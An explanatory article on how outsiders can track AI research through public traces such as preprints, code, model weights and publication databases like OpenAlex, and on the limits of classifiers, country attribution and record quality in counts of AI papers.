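# Open tools for monitoring AI research activity and their limits

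## What can an outsider see of AI research?

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) involves designing, training and testing computer systems for tasks such as writing, programming and recognising images. Universities, companies and government institutes do most of this work out of public view, but much of it eventually becomes public as papers, code, downloadable models or test scores. Anything that research leaves in public view is a trace. Governments and scholars have long counted published papers, one kind of trace, through bibliometrics, the measurement of research by its publications, authors, affiliations and citations. Today a student with a laptop can go much further, free of charge, by downloading a catalogue of several hundred million scholarly works, reading code that a leading laboratory has posted, and questioning a new model on the day of its release. What the student can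 learn depends on how far the research has progressed.

### One project, from experiment to product

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, is a convenient example because it publishes a lot. In April 2026 it released V4, a pair of large language models. One of the techniques it used, abbreviated mHC, had already been public for about four months.

Language models consist of many layers, and residual connections carry the signal past each layer so that it isn't lost along the way. One design widened this channel into several parallel streams, which improved results but made training unstable. In a test model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), signals could grow by a factor of up to 3,000. A later design, mHC, restricts how the streams mix so that their average strength stays constant.

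DeepSeek's staff worked this out in experiments on the company's own machines. Outsiders could see neither the experiments nor any internal report on them at the time. The first public sign was a preprint, a paper posted before or without peer review. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave the equations, the tests on the 27-billion-parameter model and the names of all 20 authors. It also mentioned "in-house large-scale training", in which four streams added 6.7% to the training time. Outsiders know of that run only because the researchers chose to mention it.

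The next clue came from code. In January 2026, developers reading FlashMLA, a DeepSeek program library on the code-sharing site GitHub, noticed the identifier "MODEL1" beside that of the company's existing model, with a different memory layout. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) described the find, along with earlier reports of a mid-February release and speculation that the new model would use mHC and a second published technique, Engram. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, almost ten weeks later than expected. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists mHC but not Engram among the main upgrades. Outside observers who followed these clues closely were right that a new architecture was coming, but only half right about its contents and wrong about the release date.

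On release day, DeepSeek (2026) announced that the models were open to download and that its API, an interface through which other programs can query a model, was live. Gordon (2026) covered the launch for Fortune the same day in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. The download contains the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, and a configuration file. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a data page from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, lists the settings in that file, including four parallel streams, as in the December preprint. An outsider can therefore confirm that mHC went into the product, which the preprint alone could not show. By the end of the month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, had evaluated the larger V4 model and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

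Other projects pass through the same stages, though not always in this order.

| Stage | Trace | Who can see it | What records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | None | The team and its managers | Company systems only |
| Internal report | None, barring a leak | Company staff | Company systems only |
| Preprint | Text, authors, affiliations, references | Everyone | Publication databases |
| Code | Files, dated changes, contributors' names | Everyone, if the repository is public | Code repositories such as GitHub |
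| Weights | Parameters, configuration file, licence | Everyone, if the developer releases them | Model repositories such as Hugging Face |
| API | The model's answers | Anyone with an account | Benchmarks and other tests |
| Press coverage | Dates, claims, quotations | Everyone | News archives |

For many projects, some of these rows are empty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released through an API, with no weights to examine. Other work is never made public.

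### Three meanings of "free"

An open tool is a database, interface or method that anyone can use free of charge, even if it relies on paid data. These tools can differ greatly in what they give the user.

OpenAlex, a nonprofit catalogue of scholarly works, puts its records in the public domain, so anyone may download all 480 million of them for free, share them and build on them. If an analyst publishes a count based on these records, a critic can download the same records and repeat the count.

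Outsiders can check less when a free tool relies on paid data. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs a free dashboard, the Country Activity Tracker, which compares countries by AI papers, patents and private investment. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the tracker, the investment figures come from Crunchbase, a commercial database, and the patent figures come partly from commercial suppliers. The papers come from ETO's Merged Academic Corpus of more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists open sources, including OpenAlex, and one commercial source, The Lens, whose licence terms prevent ETO from releasing the corpus, so visitors can see the totals but cannot recompute them. They can still check some of ETO's judgements about which papers concern AI, because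 a separate dataset, the Emerging Technology Overlay, provides ETO's subject labels for OpenAlex papers as a download, according to its *Documentation*.

OpenAlex gives away its data but charges for access through its API. According to OpenAlex's *Pricing Overview*, every account gets $1 of free use per day, after which the user must prepay or buy an annual plan, starting at $5,000. OpenAlex's *new features and usage-based pricing* puts the cost of retrieving the records of all 694,000 works by Finnish authors at about $0.70, and the cost of a thousand searches at $1. At the Finnish rate, fetching the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 would cost about 26 cents, which the daily allowance would cover, but the user would first have to identify them.

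The main benefit of paying for OpenAlex is fresher data. Its *Products Overview* describes the free bulk copy as a quarterly release, whereas complete daily updates start with the $10,000 plan. The free copy of the whole catalogue may therefore be three months old, but users can still get last week's papers on one topic within the $1 daily allowance.

### Who looks, and for what

Most users want to know one of five things: how much AI research is being done, who is doing it, what subjects it covers, how good the results are, and what will come next. The tools differ in which of these questions they can help answer.

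Governments tend to ask who is ahead. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI's tasks include assessing American and rival AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The Country Activity Tracker helps show who does the research, but its investment figures exclude publicly traded companies, including the biggest technology firms, which could mislead a finance ministry. To find out how good the results of that research are, CAISI had to test V4 itself.

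Journalists usually report on single events. In its story, TechNode used a few lines of code to try to establish what one company would do next.

Another ETO tool, the Map of Science, helps safety researchers see how much of the field's effort goes into making AI systems safe, and where. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the map sorts the literature into nearly 92,000 clusters by citation links and text similarity. Users can pick out the clusters in which at least a tenth of recent papers concern AI safety, then look up which organisations publish the most in them.

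The simplest trend for forecasters to track is volume. Stanford HAI's count of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. The Map of Science also flags about 5% of its clusters for "extreme growth", meaning 8% or more a year over the next three years. Its model predicts only growth in papers, based on the age of a cluster's papers and citations, its past growth and its presence in top journals and conferences. This is a more modest form of the automated early warning that the US intelligence programme FUSE pursued from 2010 to 2017.

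### Five tests for a number

Coverage is the share of the relevant papers, projects or models that a source contains. Stanford HAI takes its figures on open-source AI projects from GitHub, which has incomplete coverage of Chinese projects because developers in China often post their code on the domestic sites Gitee and GitCode. Its figure for China's share of the more visible projects, 11% in 2025, is therefore probably too low, and GitHub data cannot show by how much.

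Classifiers, the programs that decide whether a paper belongs to a subject, sometimes include papers that do not belong and miss papers that do. Precision is the percentage of the papers they select that belong to the subject, and recall is the percentage of the subject's papers that they find. ETO measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for its AI safety classifier. Given 1,000 real safety papers, a classifier with those rates would find 798 and wrongly include about 294 others, for a total of 1,092. That total is only 9% too high because the errors nearly cancel, but more than a quarter of the listed papers do not belong there, and a fifth of the real ones are missing. These errors matter less to a user who wants a trend than to one who wants to identify individual papers.

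Attribution means assigning work to the right person, organisation or country. Tools usually infer the country from the affiliation, the institution an author names on a paper, so a paper with a missing or garbled affiliation may be left without a country. In the AI Index, 39.3% of AI publications from 2024 had no country assigned, more than twice the share of any single country. Stanford HAI thinks the jump in this share probably reflects changes in the underlying records, so it is weak evidence of where the research took place.

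Lag is the delay between a piece of research and its trace appearing in a tool. The 2026 AI Index covers models up to 2025 but papers only up to 2024, and ETO warns that the latest two years in its corpus may be materially incomplete. Dates on a preprint server can also mislead. SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek submitted the V4 report to arXiv, the main server for AI preprints, on April 26, but the report's identifier is from June. An analyst who dated papers by identifier would place V4 about two months after the public could download it.

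A measure resists manipulation if it is hard to change without doing the research. GitHub held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, most of them personal or experimental. Stanford HAI therefore also counts only the projects with at least ten stars, which users give with one click to show interest. That leaves 206,880 projects, under 4% of the total. The filter removes a lot of clutter, but ten friends with free accounts could star an empty project and get it counted. A claim about a downloadable model's performance is harder to fake, because a sceptic can rerun the test.

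### Activity and progress

A paper, a code change (a "commit") or an upload shows that someone did some work. Progress means that a system can do something no earlier system could, or can do a task better or more cheaply than earlier systems. Tools that count papers, commits and uploads measure activity. The AI Index shows that different measures can rank countries differently. China accounted for 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and 20.6% of citations, against 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States, yet the United States released 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30.

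China's lead in publication volume appears secure. The publications not assigned to a country could overturn it only if a very large share of them were American. The AI Index also covers only English-language publications, which is more likely to understate China's output than to inflate it.

The split between universities and companies is even wider. Academia produced 68% of the 2024 publications with a known affiliation, and industry about 11%. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, industry alone made 87 and academia alone made one. Industry's count among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable models grew. Someone who looked only at paper counts might have concluded that companies were pulling back from leading AI research.

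Part of the explanation is that a count gives every paper the same weight, so the mHC preprint adds as much to a yearly total as the least consequential paper. Incentives also differ, since an academic career depends on publication, while a company can sell an improvement without describing it.

Counts of notable models are a closer measure of AI progress than counts of papers, but still an indirect one. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the list, selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, so a model can qualify without being the most capable of its day. Fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but that doesn't mean AI got worse. A count of 50 American models to 30 Chinese ones doesn't show how far apart the two countries' best models are in capability.

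Checking whether rapid growth in research brings real gains requires a test of performance. In *Measuring AI Development*, CSET proposed combining publication data with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and tried the method on speaker recognition, image synthesis and re-identification. Estimates can differ depending on the benchmarks used. DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier based on reasoning tests, while CAISI estimated eight months using a wider set of benchmarks.

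## How do free databases decide which papers count as AI research?

Fetching the records of a year's AI papers from OpenAlex costs only cents, but picking them out of the rest of the catalogue is hard. Nobody keeps a register of AI research, and many papers are borderline, such as a hospital's trial of a program that analyzes X-rays. Every published count therefore depends on the database and the rule used to search it, and changing either can change the count.

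### Where the records come from

Researchers upload their own preprints to arXiv and tag each with one or more subjects from a fixed list, which has about 40 entries for computer science alone. Volunteer editors review and correct the tags. The site is free, and its tags provide a large set of expert judgments about each paper's subject. But arXiv covers only part of the literature. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), CSET's comparison of methods for finding AI papers, reports that AI papers began to appear there only around 2010 and that 99% of the site's papers are in English.

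Semantic Scholar, a free search engine run by the Seattle nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, collects papers published elsewhere. *S2ORC*, by Lo, Wang and colleagues, describes an early open release of its data, which combined the holdings of hundreds of publishers and digital archives into a corpus of 81.1 million English-language papers. Only 8.1 million came with machine-readable full text.

Many analysts relied on Microsoft Academic Graph, a free catalogue that also sorted papers by subject, until Microsoft closed it in 2021. CSET, which had been using the subject labels, had to write its own software to keep producing them. OpenAlex started as a replacement for the catalogue and now takes most of its new records from Crossref, where publishers register their articles, and from repositories such as arXiv.

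OpenAlex changed its terms in 2026 and now requires a key for all but a few trial calls to its API. The key is free and takes about 30 seconds to get. Looking up a single work costs nothing. For other requests, each user gets a dollar of free usage a day, which covers 10,000 filtered requests, or up to a million records. A student could therefore collect all nine million works from Japan in nine days without paying. Full text costs one cent per file. Downloading all 258,000 AI papers of 2024 would cost about $2,580 if OpenAlex held them all as files, but nearly all the methods below use only titles and abstracts.

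The Merged Academic Corpus supplies the papers for ETO's Country Activity Tracker and Map of Science. Every week a program adds new records from OpenAlex, The Lens, arXiv, Semantic Scholar and the machine-learning site Papers with Code. The same paper often arrives several times, so the program merges two records if, for example, they share a title and a year. After merging, ETO has no abstract for 51% of the articles, so for these a classifier can use at most their titles.

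ETO's pages are inconsistent about which paid data the tools use. In 2023 the corpus included Web of Science, Clarivate's subscription database, and ETO still credits it on *CAT*, the front page of the Country Activity Tracker. The more detailed corpus documentation no longer lists it, so the credit probably predates ETO's change of sources in October 2025. The corpus also no longer includes China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database that it included in 2023. ETO says that it and many other organisations outside China can no longer access some Chinese sources.

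*The Science Data Lake* (Wilinski, 2026) combines eight open sources, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, into a dataset of 293 million papers that users can host on their own computers. It uses no commercial data and is about the size of ETO's corpus, but users still have to decide which papers concern AI.

### Four ways to find an AI paper

The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for certain terms. CSET's staff began with obvious ones such as "machine learning", found other terms that often appeared in the same papers, and kept those that usually indicated AI research. They ended up with 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. A paper that contains any of them counts as AI research.

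Some terms on the list are too broad. Psychologists, for example, use "spatial learning" and "associative learning" when they write about rats. Other terms are missing because CSET drew up the list in 2019 and 2020. An abstract whose only AI terms were "transformer" and "large language model" would match nothing. Dunham, Melot and Murdick measured how quickly such a list goes out of date by testing an earlier version on arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019 (*Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, 2021). It did best on papers from 2019, the year they wrote it, and steadily worse on older ones.

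Experts disagree about which terms identify AI research, so asking them for a better list doesn't solve the problem. The publisher Elsevier cut 800,000 candidate terms to 797 and sent them to outside specialists, but Dunham and colleagues report that the specialists could not agree on a set that covered the field without including too much else. For *When AI Meets Science* (2026), Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas asked four colleagues from sociology, archaeology, law and media studies to sort a list that grew to 115 terms, and all four classified the same 60 as AI-related.

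A second method, fields of study, comes from Microsoft Academic Graph. For each subject in a fixed list, software converts Wikipedia articles and the academic sources they cite into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then creates an embedding for each paper and scores how closely it matches those of the subjects. CSET counted a paper as AI research if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three best-matching subfields. Because every paper gets scores for many subjects, an analyst can also look for combinations, such as papers that match both AI and biology.

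OpenAlex assigns its own subject labels to papers, so users can search for AI research with a single filter. Poleg's personal dashboard, *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, selects articles whose main topic falls under OpenAlex's artificial intelligence category. By that measure, Chinese institutions appeared on roughly twice as many AI papers in 2025 as American ones.

The third method uses the tags on arXiv as training data. CSET chose six: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, and robotics. It then trained a classifier on about 1.1 million arXiv papers, some 173,000 of which had at least one of those tags. The classifier predicts from a paper's title and abstract whether it would have one of the tags, and it can be run on papers that aren't on arXiv, as long as they have an English title or abstract.

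CSET's classifier reproduces how authors and editors tag papers, so CSET didn't have to write a definition of AI and can retrain the classifier as tagging habits change. Choosing the tags still involves some judgement. CSET left out information retrieval, for instance, although 42% of the arXiv papers with that as their main subject also had one of the six chosen tags.

The fourth method classifies a paper by its citation cluster. In the version that CSET tested, software grouped papers that cited one another into more than 120,000 clusters. If an older arXiv-trained classifier or, for Chinese text, a keyword search identified most of the papers in a cluster as AI research, every paper in the cluster counted. This method includes papers in languages that the classifier cannot handle, but it also includes papers that merely cite AI research heavily and leaves out AI papers in clusters that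 are mostly about something else.

CSET has since added text similarity to the citation links. According to ETO, an algorithm searches the combined network for groups of papers with many internal links and few external ones. Different runs can give different groups, so the software first sets aside poorly connected papers and all papers less than 1,000 days old. It then forms groups from the rest, breaks up any with fewer than 50 papers, and adds each paper it set aside to the group with the strongest links to it. New papers therefore join groups formed from older papers, which matters for the forecasts ETO makes from those groups.

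### CSET's comparison

In 2023, Schoeberl and colleagues applied all four methods to the same 72.6 million papers, published since 2010 and linked by citation to at least one other paper. Nobody knew which of these papers were AI research, so the researchers could compare the methods only with one another. They measured errors on two smaller collections: tagged arXiv papers and 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences.

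| | Keywords | Fields of study | arXiv classifier | Citation clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers found, in millions | 2.49 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 1.73 |
| Share that no other method found | 28% | 22% | 23% | 10% |
| Share with a Chinese affiliation | 44% | 41% | 38% | 35% |
| Share with a US affiliation | 13% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Recall on conference papers | 50% | 44% | 81% | 76% |
| Precision on arXiv papers | 79% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
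| Recall on arXiv papers | 62% | 64% | 87% | 72% |

Three of the methods gave totals within 10% of each other but selected substantially different papers. About five million papers counted as AI research under at least one method, 2.6 million under two or more, and only about 595,000 under all four. Fields of study and the arXiv classifier gave totals within 10,000 papers of each other, yet only 56% of the papers that either one selected also appeared in the other's results.

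Every method found far more papers from China than from the United States, but the ratio varied. Keyword search found 3.4 papers with a Chinese affiliation for each one with a US affiliation, and citation clusters found 2.7. Language probably explains part of the difference. The keyword list included Chinese terms, and 26% of the keyword results had a title or abstract in Chinese, compared with 19% for the arXiv classifier and 16% for the clusters.

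AI researchers regard the 13 conferences in the test as the top of their field, and a keyword list that specialists had spent months refining missed half of the papers. But the test counts every paper at these conferences as AI research, and some clearly are not. One paper that the arXiv classifier "missed" measured trade on Silk Road, an online black market, and had appeared at a conference about the World Wide Web.

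Later figures for individual conferences help to separate real misses from papers of that kind. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, ran an arXiv-trained classifier on a smaller set of papers from the same 13 conferences. It recognised 21% of papers from the web conference and 21% from an information retrieval conference, where low scores are not very surprising. It also recognised only 73% of papers from NeurIPS and 70% from ICML, which is much harder to excuse because these are two of the main machine-learning conferences.

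Overall, the classifier recognised 73% of the papers in this test, compared with 81% in 2023. Both figures may be too high, because many conference papers are also on arXiv and could have been in the training data. CSET still reasonably recommended the classifier for English text, since it beat the other methods on both collections. For Chinese text, CSET recommended keywords, although it had not tested them on Chinese papers.

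### The right total from the wrong papers

The errors of CSET's arXiv classifier nearly cancel out in the total count, as they do for ETO's AI safety classifier. CSET measured 89% precision and 87% recall on arXiv. At those rates, the classifier would find 870 of 1,000 real AI papers, miss 130, and wrongly include about 107 others, for a total of about 977.

Country shares are less forgiving than totals, because the errors may not fall evenly. Say that 400 of the 1,000 papers are Chinese. Two classifiers could have identical precision and recall and still make different mistakes, as in this invented case:

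| | Truth | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI papers found | 400 | 320 | 368 |
| Other AI papers found | 600 | 550 | 502 |
| Chinese papers wrongly selected | 0 | 21 | 64 |
| Other papers wrongly selected | 0 | 86 | 43 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | 977 |
| China's share | 40% | 35% | 44% |

China's share is 35% in one case and 44% in the other, even though the total and the test scores are the same. CSET found the same range across its four methods, although those also differed in their totals and scores. A user who sees only a classifier's overall precision and recall can't tell which countries' shares it overstates or understates.

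The classifier's 89% precision may not carry over to other databases. About 16% of the papers in CSET's arXiv test were AI research, while Toney-Wails and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.8% for the scientific literature as a whole. On arXiv, the classifier wrongly selected about 2% of the papers on other subjects. If it did so at the same rate across all of science, where those papers make up a larger share, precision would drop to about 63%. The real figure is probably higher, because arXiv has many papers on statistics and signal processing, which are harder to distinguish from AI research than papers on medieval poetry, but a test on arXiv alone cannot show how much higher.

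### Language models as labellers

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by asking a general-purpose language model whether a paper is about AI. Toney-Wails and colleagues tried this on a sample of arXiv papers with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They tested nine prompts, asking the model to answer as a reader, a researcher or an expert. The role made little difference, but telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to choose "AI" only when confident raised its accuracy by almost 14 percentage points on average.

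With the best prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the arXiv tags 94% of the time, compared with 96% for a classifier the researchers had trained on those tags. High accuracy is easy to reach when most papers aren't AI research. If 16% are, a program that always answers "not AI" will be right 84% of the time. Another classifier in the same study, trained on OpenAlex's subject labels, was 93% accurate but missed 40% of the AI papers. The researchers also suspected that GPT-4 had memorised some arXiv papers along with their tags.

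Their next experiment is better evidence. They had the model label about 76,000 OpenAlex papers from all of science, then trained a small classifier on those labels. It identified 82% of the conference papers, nine percentage points more than the classifier trained on arXiv tags, even though its training set contained fewer than 1,300 AI papers. One likely reason is that its training set included non-AI papers from every discipline, while the arXiv classifier's included them only from technical fields. However, the conference test measures only recall, and on papers that GPT had labelled, the new classifier's precision was only 70%.

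ETO now uses a language model for two narrower subjects. To find research on large language models, it uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the paper from that summary. ETO runs this only on papers that the arXiv-trained classifier has already marked as AI, so any paper that classifier misses is left out. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that this method found more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024.

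Language models can also distinguish studies that used AI from those that only discussed it, which keyword searches do badly. A sociologist's essay on chatbots and a biologist's paper on a neural network for sorting cells may contain the same terms. Castro-Torres and colleagues gave a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the abstracts of 227 million works in OpenAlex. The model first copied out the sentences about methods, then listed the methods and marked each one as AI or not. To check the results, three people independently read each of 911 abstracts.

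Labelling the whole catalogue took 92 hours on 96 data-centre processors, or about 8,800 processor-hours. The data and the model were free, but few students have access to that much computing power. The resulting count also measures something different from the others in this section, since it includes cancer studies that use a neural network but not essays about AI policy.

Classifiers are judged against labels assigned by people, who don't always agree with each other. When ETO was building its classifier for AI safety papers, two people independently labelled 256 papers and agreed on 75% of them. On a subject where people disagree this often, differences of a few percentage points between classifiers mean little.

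### Why two counts of AI papers differ

The AI Index and ETO publish widely different counts of English-language AI papers. For the AI Index, Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 papers for 2024 by running the CSO Classifier, a free program, on OpenAlex records. The classifier uses a map of about 15,000 computer-science topics and the relationships between them. It looks for topic names in a paper's title and abstract, uses embeddings to add related topics, removes those that don't fit with the rest, and adds the broader areas to which the remaining topics belong.

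ETO's Research Almanac, a free dashboard, lists 459,932 Chinese papers for 2019 to 2024 and gives China's share as 25%, which implies a world total of about 1.84 million. Even at 258,000 papers a year, the AI Index's total for those six years would be only 1.55 million.

Estimating ETO's count for 2024 alone takes some guesswork. ETO shows that output grew 119% in China, 35% in the United States and 212% in India between 2019 and 2024. If the world's output grew by 50% to 130% over that period, in equal yearly steps, ETO's 2024 count would be roughly 370,000 to 430,000, about one and a half times the AI Index figure.

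Differences in scope explain part of the gap. The AI Index counts only papers in computer science, while ETO includes AI papers from every discipline. Nearly 200,000 of ETO's papers from the six years apply AI to medicine, and their annual number grew by 213% over that period. If the increase was the same each year, as assumed above, about 50,000 of them date from 2024. These could account for at most 30% to 45% of the gap, and less if the AI Index counts some of them as computer science. Applications in other disciplines, such as chemistry or engineering, would explain more of it.

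The rest must come from the databases and the classifiers. ETO uses other sources besides OpenAlex, which should raise its count. The effect of the classifiers is harder to predict, because a topic map and a model trained on arXiv tags will classify many borderline papers differently, even within computer science.

China's share differs between sources even more than the totals do. It is 17.8% in the AI Index, 25% in ETO's Almanac and 35% to 44% in CSET's 2023 comparison. The difference in years covered cannot be the main reason, since China's output has grown faster than that of the United States and the lowest share is the most recent. CSET's 2023 corpus included a large Chinese database and papers in Chinese, whereas the Almanac counts only English-language papers. The AI Index also includes many papers with no country assigned, which lowers every country's share.

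Comparing China directly with the United States avoids some of the trouble with missing countries. The AI Index has 2.4 Chinese papers for every American one, and the Almanac has 1.8. These sources all put China first, but anyone stating the size of its lead has to name the source, the years and the languages covered.

Charts that reuse the data can introduce further differences. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described ETO's series as covering papers in English and Chinese. The next edition, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), says the series covers only papers with an English title or abstract. Our World in Data also calculates its world total by adding up the country totals, so it counts a paper with authors in both China and the United States twice and leaves out papers with no known country.

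An outsider could measure how much of the gap between the AI Index and ETO is due to their classifiers. The CSO Classifier is public, and so are ETO's labels for OpenAlex works, although these are blank for works with no English title or abstract. Comparing the classifier's results with ETO's labels on the same computer-science papers from 2024 would remove the differences in database and discipline, and any remaining gap would come from the two definitions of AI.

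## How accurate are free publication records beside paid ones?

Counts of AI papers also depend on the quality of the records. Many universities pay for cleaner records from Web of Science or Elsevier's Scopus, where editors or expert boards choose the journals each one covers. OpenAlex includes nearly everything it can find and leaves the filtering to users.

Most comparisons of the three used a version of OpenAlex that no longer exists. In November 2025 OpenAlex released a rebuilt catalogue called Walden, and it has been correcting it since. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared copies from September 2025 and February 2026, looking at works published from 2018 to 2024. The number of journal articles rose by only 1%, but repository records rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million. Walden also came with an "expansion pack" of lower-quality records, which standard searches leave out. Older findings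 about journal coverage therefore probably still hold, but findings about other kinds of work need rechecking.

### Records, references and document types

Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado (2026), in *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information*, reviewed earlier studies and made their own count of journal articles, reviews and letters from 2015 to 2024. The last row of the table comes from one of the studies they reviewed. Both their data and that study predate the Walden rebuild.

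| | OpenAlex | Scopus | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal publications, in millions | 54.1 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Of these, mathematics and computer science | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Share labelled as English | 77.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| Labelled as Chinese, in millions | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| References in 16.8 million articles that all three contain, in millions | 586 | 727 | 725 |

OpenAlex, which is free, has most of the journal papers in the paid databases Scopus and Web of Science. In mathematics and computer science, it had 87% of the Scopus papers and 95% of those in Web of Science. It also covers many journals that the paid databases leave out. Of more than 25,000 journals that use free publishing software, most of them in the Global South, OpenAlex indexed 64%, Scopus 6% and Web of Science 1%.

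OpenAlex had about a fifth fewer references for the same articles, mainly because it drops references to works that are not in its catalogue. It had slightly more references per article than the other two databases (34.9 against 33.4) when the count included only works that each database indexes. Citation links between recent journal articles are therefore more complete than you would expect from the totals.

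References are missing more often in the rest of the catalogue. Borrego and Urbano searched the catalogue in late November 2025 and found no references for 64% of its 271 million works (*OpenAlex*, 2025). Walden has improved reference coverage for some publishers. Haupka found 15% more references in journal articles from IEEE, a large engineering publisher.

Document type is a clear weakness of OpenAlex. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, matched 6.6 million records from 2021 to 2023 found in both Web of Science and a February 2024 copy of OpenAlex, well before Walden. OpenAlex labelled 303,582 of them as articles or reviews when Web of Science classed them as something else, usually an editorial or a book review. The researchers checked 645 of these and found that OpenAlex was wrong about 93.5%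 of them. At that rate, it had misclassified about 284,000 records, or 4.3% of the total. The same calculation for Web of Science gives about 6,200 errors, or 0.1%.

Walden doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAlex from labelling editorials as articles. The share of journal records labelled "article" hardly changed, and when Borrego and Urbano searched for titles containing "new editor in chief", OpenAlex classed 74% of the 1,751 results as articles. A count of AI articles in OpenAlex is therefore likely to include some editorials about chatbots.

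The free records did better on other metadata fields. OpenAlex and Web of Science gave different numbers of authors for 1.2% of articles and reviews. Mongeon and colleagues checked 127 of these that had no research group among the authors, and OpenAlex had the correct number in about three-quarters of them. Publication years differed for 8.1%, mostly because OpenAlex tends to use the year a paper first appeared online and Web of Science uses the year of the journal issue. Both choices are defensible, but a paper posted in December can be assigned to different years in the two databases.

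### Chinese papers labelled as English

OpenAlex's software infers a paper's language from its title and abstract, so it can label a Chinese paper with an English abstract as English. Céspedes et al. (2025) checked 6,836 articles by hand, before Walden, and found that OpenAlex overestimated the share in English (*Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*). According to Mongeon and colleagues' summary of the study, OpenAlex labelled 75% of articles as English, and about 7% of all articles had that label by mistake.

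The effect on Chinese is much larger. Among the articles and reviews that Mongeon and colleagues matched, Web of Science labelled 3,915 as Chinese and OpenAlex only 394. They checked 105 papers that Web of Science labelled as Chinese and OpenAlex as English, and 102 were in Chinese. Web of Science also mislabelled about half of a sample of papers that it alone listed as English.

*Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the Chinese-language papers mislabelled as English to records from the Chinese database China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI). The problem was worst for papers from before 2016. A count limited to English by OpenAlex's label will include some Chinese-language papers, especially from earlier years, which would make China's growth look slower than it was. OpenAlex also listed only the first author for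 1,621 papers from CNKI.

### Affiliations

Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, studied 13 million journal articles and found that affiliations, which OpenAlex needs to assign a country, were becoming scarcer. The main cause was probably that publishers had not supplied them to Crossref, but OpenAlex's move to Walden also seems to have caused technical problems. Elsevier's journals were the most affected. In a message to other users, *Decrease in affiliation metadata* (2025), Jahn reported that only about 6% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had any affiliation data in Walden.

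These losses may partly explain why such a large share of the OpenAlex records behind the AI Index had no country. OpenAlex updated its software for matching affiliations to institutions in August and September 2026, so the share might be lower if Stanford HAI repeated the count today.

The best test of the updated data is Lovakov and Sterligov's *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026). In October 2026 they compared the two databases' paper counts for 200 German institutions from 2020 to 2025. They limited the comparison to 639 leading journals for which both databases had almost the same number of papers, so that most of the remaining differences would come from affiliations.

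OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. The gap was 2.4% in computer science and 20% in cancer research. Institutions ranked in almost the same order in both databases, with a rank correlation of 0.993, where 1 would mean identical order.

To find out why the counts differed, Lovakov and Sterligov examined 67 cases in which Scopus and OpenAlex had very different counts of one institution's papers in one journal. Across these cases, 4,645 papers were credited to the institution only in Scopus and 1,645 only in OpenAlex. For more than half of the papers credited only in Scopus, OpenAlex either lacked the relevant author's affiliation or had no affiliation text for anyone on the paper. In other cases, one database counted a hospital or shared research centre as part of a university and the other did not. Differences in publication year also contributed, as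 Scopus dated hundreds of the papers credited only in OpenAlex to 2026.

The published articles showed errors in both Scopus and OpenAlex, so Scopus cannot serve as the standard for judging OpenAlex. In one physics paper, Scopus placed an author at DESY, a German particle physics laboratory, while OpenAlex correctly gave a Belgian university. In another, OpenAlex placed an author from Antwerp in Minsk, and Scopus correctly named Antwerp but wrongly added DESY. A disagreement between the databases therefore shows only that someone should check the paper, and comparing them cannot reveal any mistakes they share.

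### Who is Xiaohong Chen?

OpenAlex lists 19,030 publications under a single author named Xiaohong Chen. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found the profile while studying authors at AI conferences. One person would have to publish 1.3 papers a day for 40 years to reach that total, so the profile almost certainly combines many people with the same name. If they averaged 20 papers each, there would be about 950 of them.

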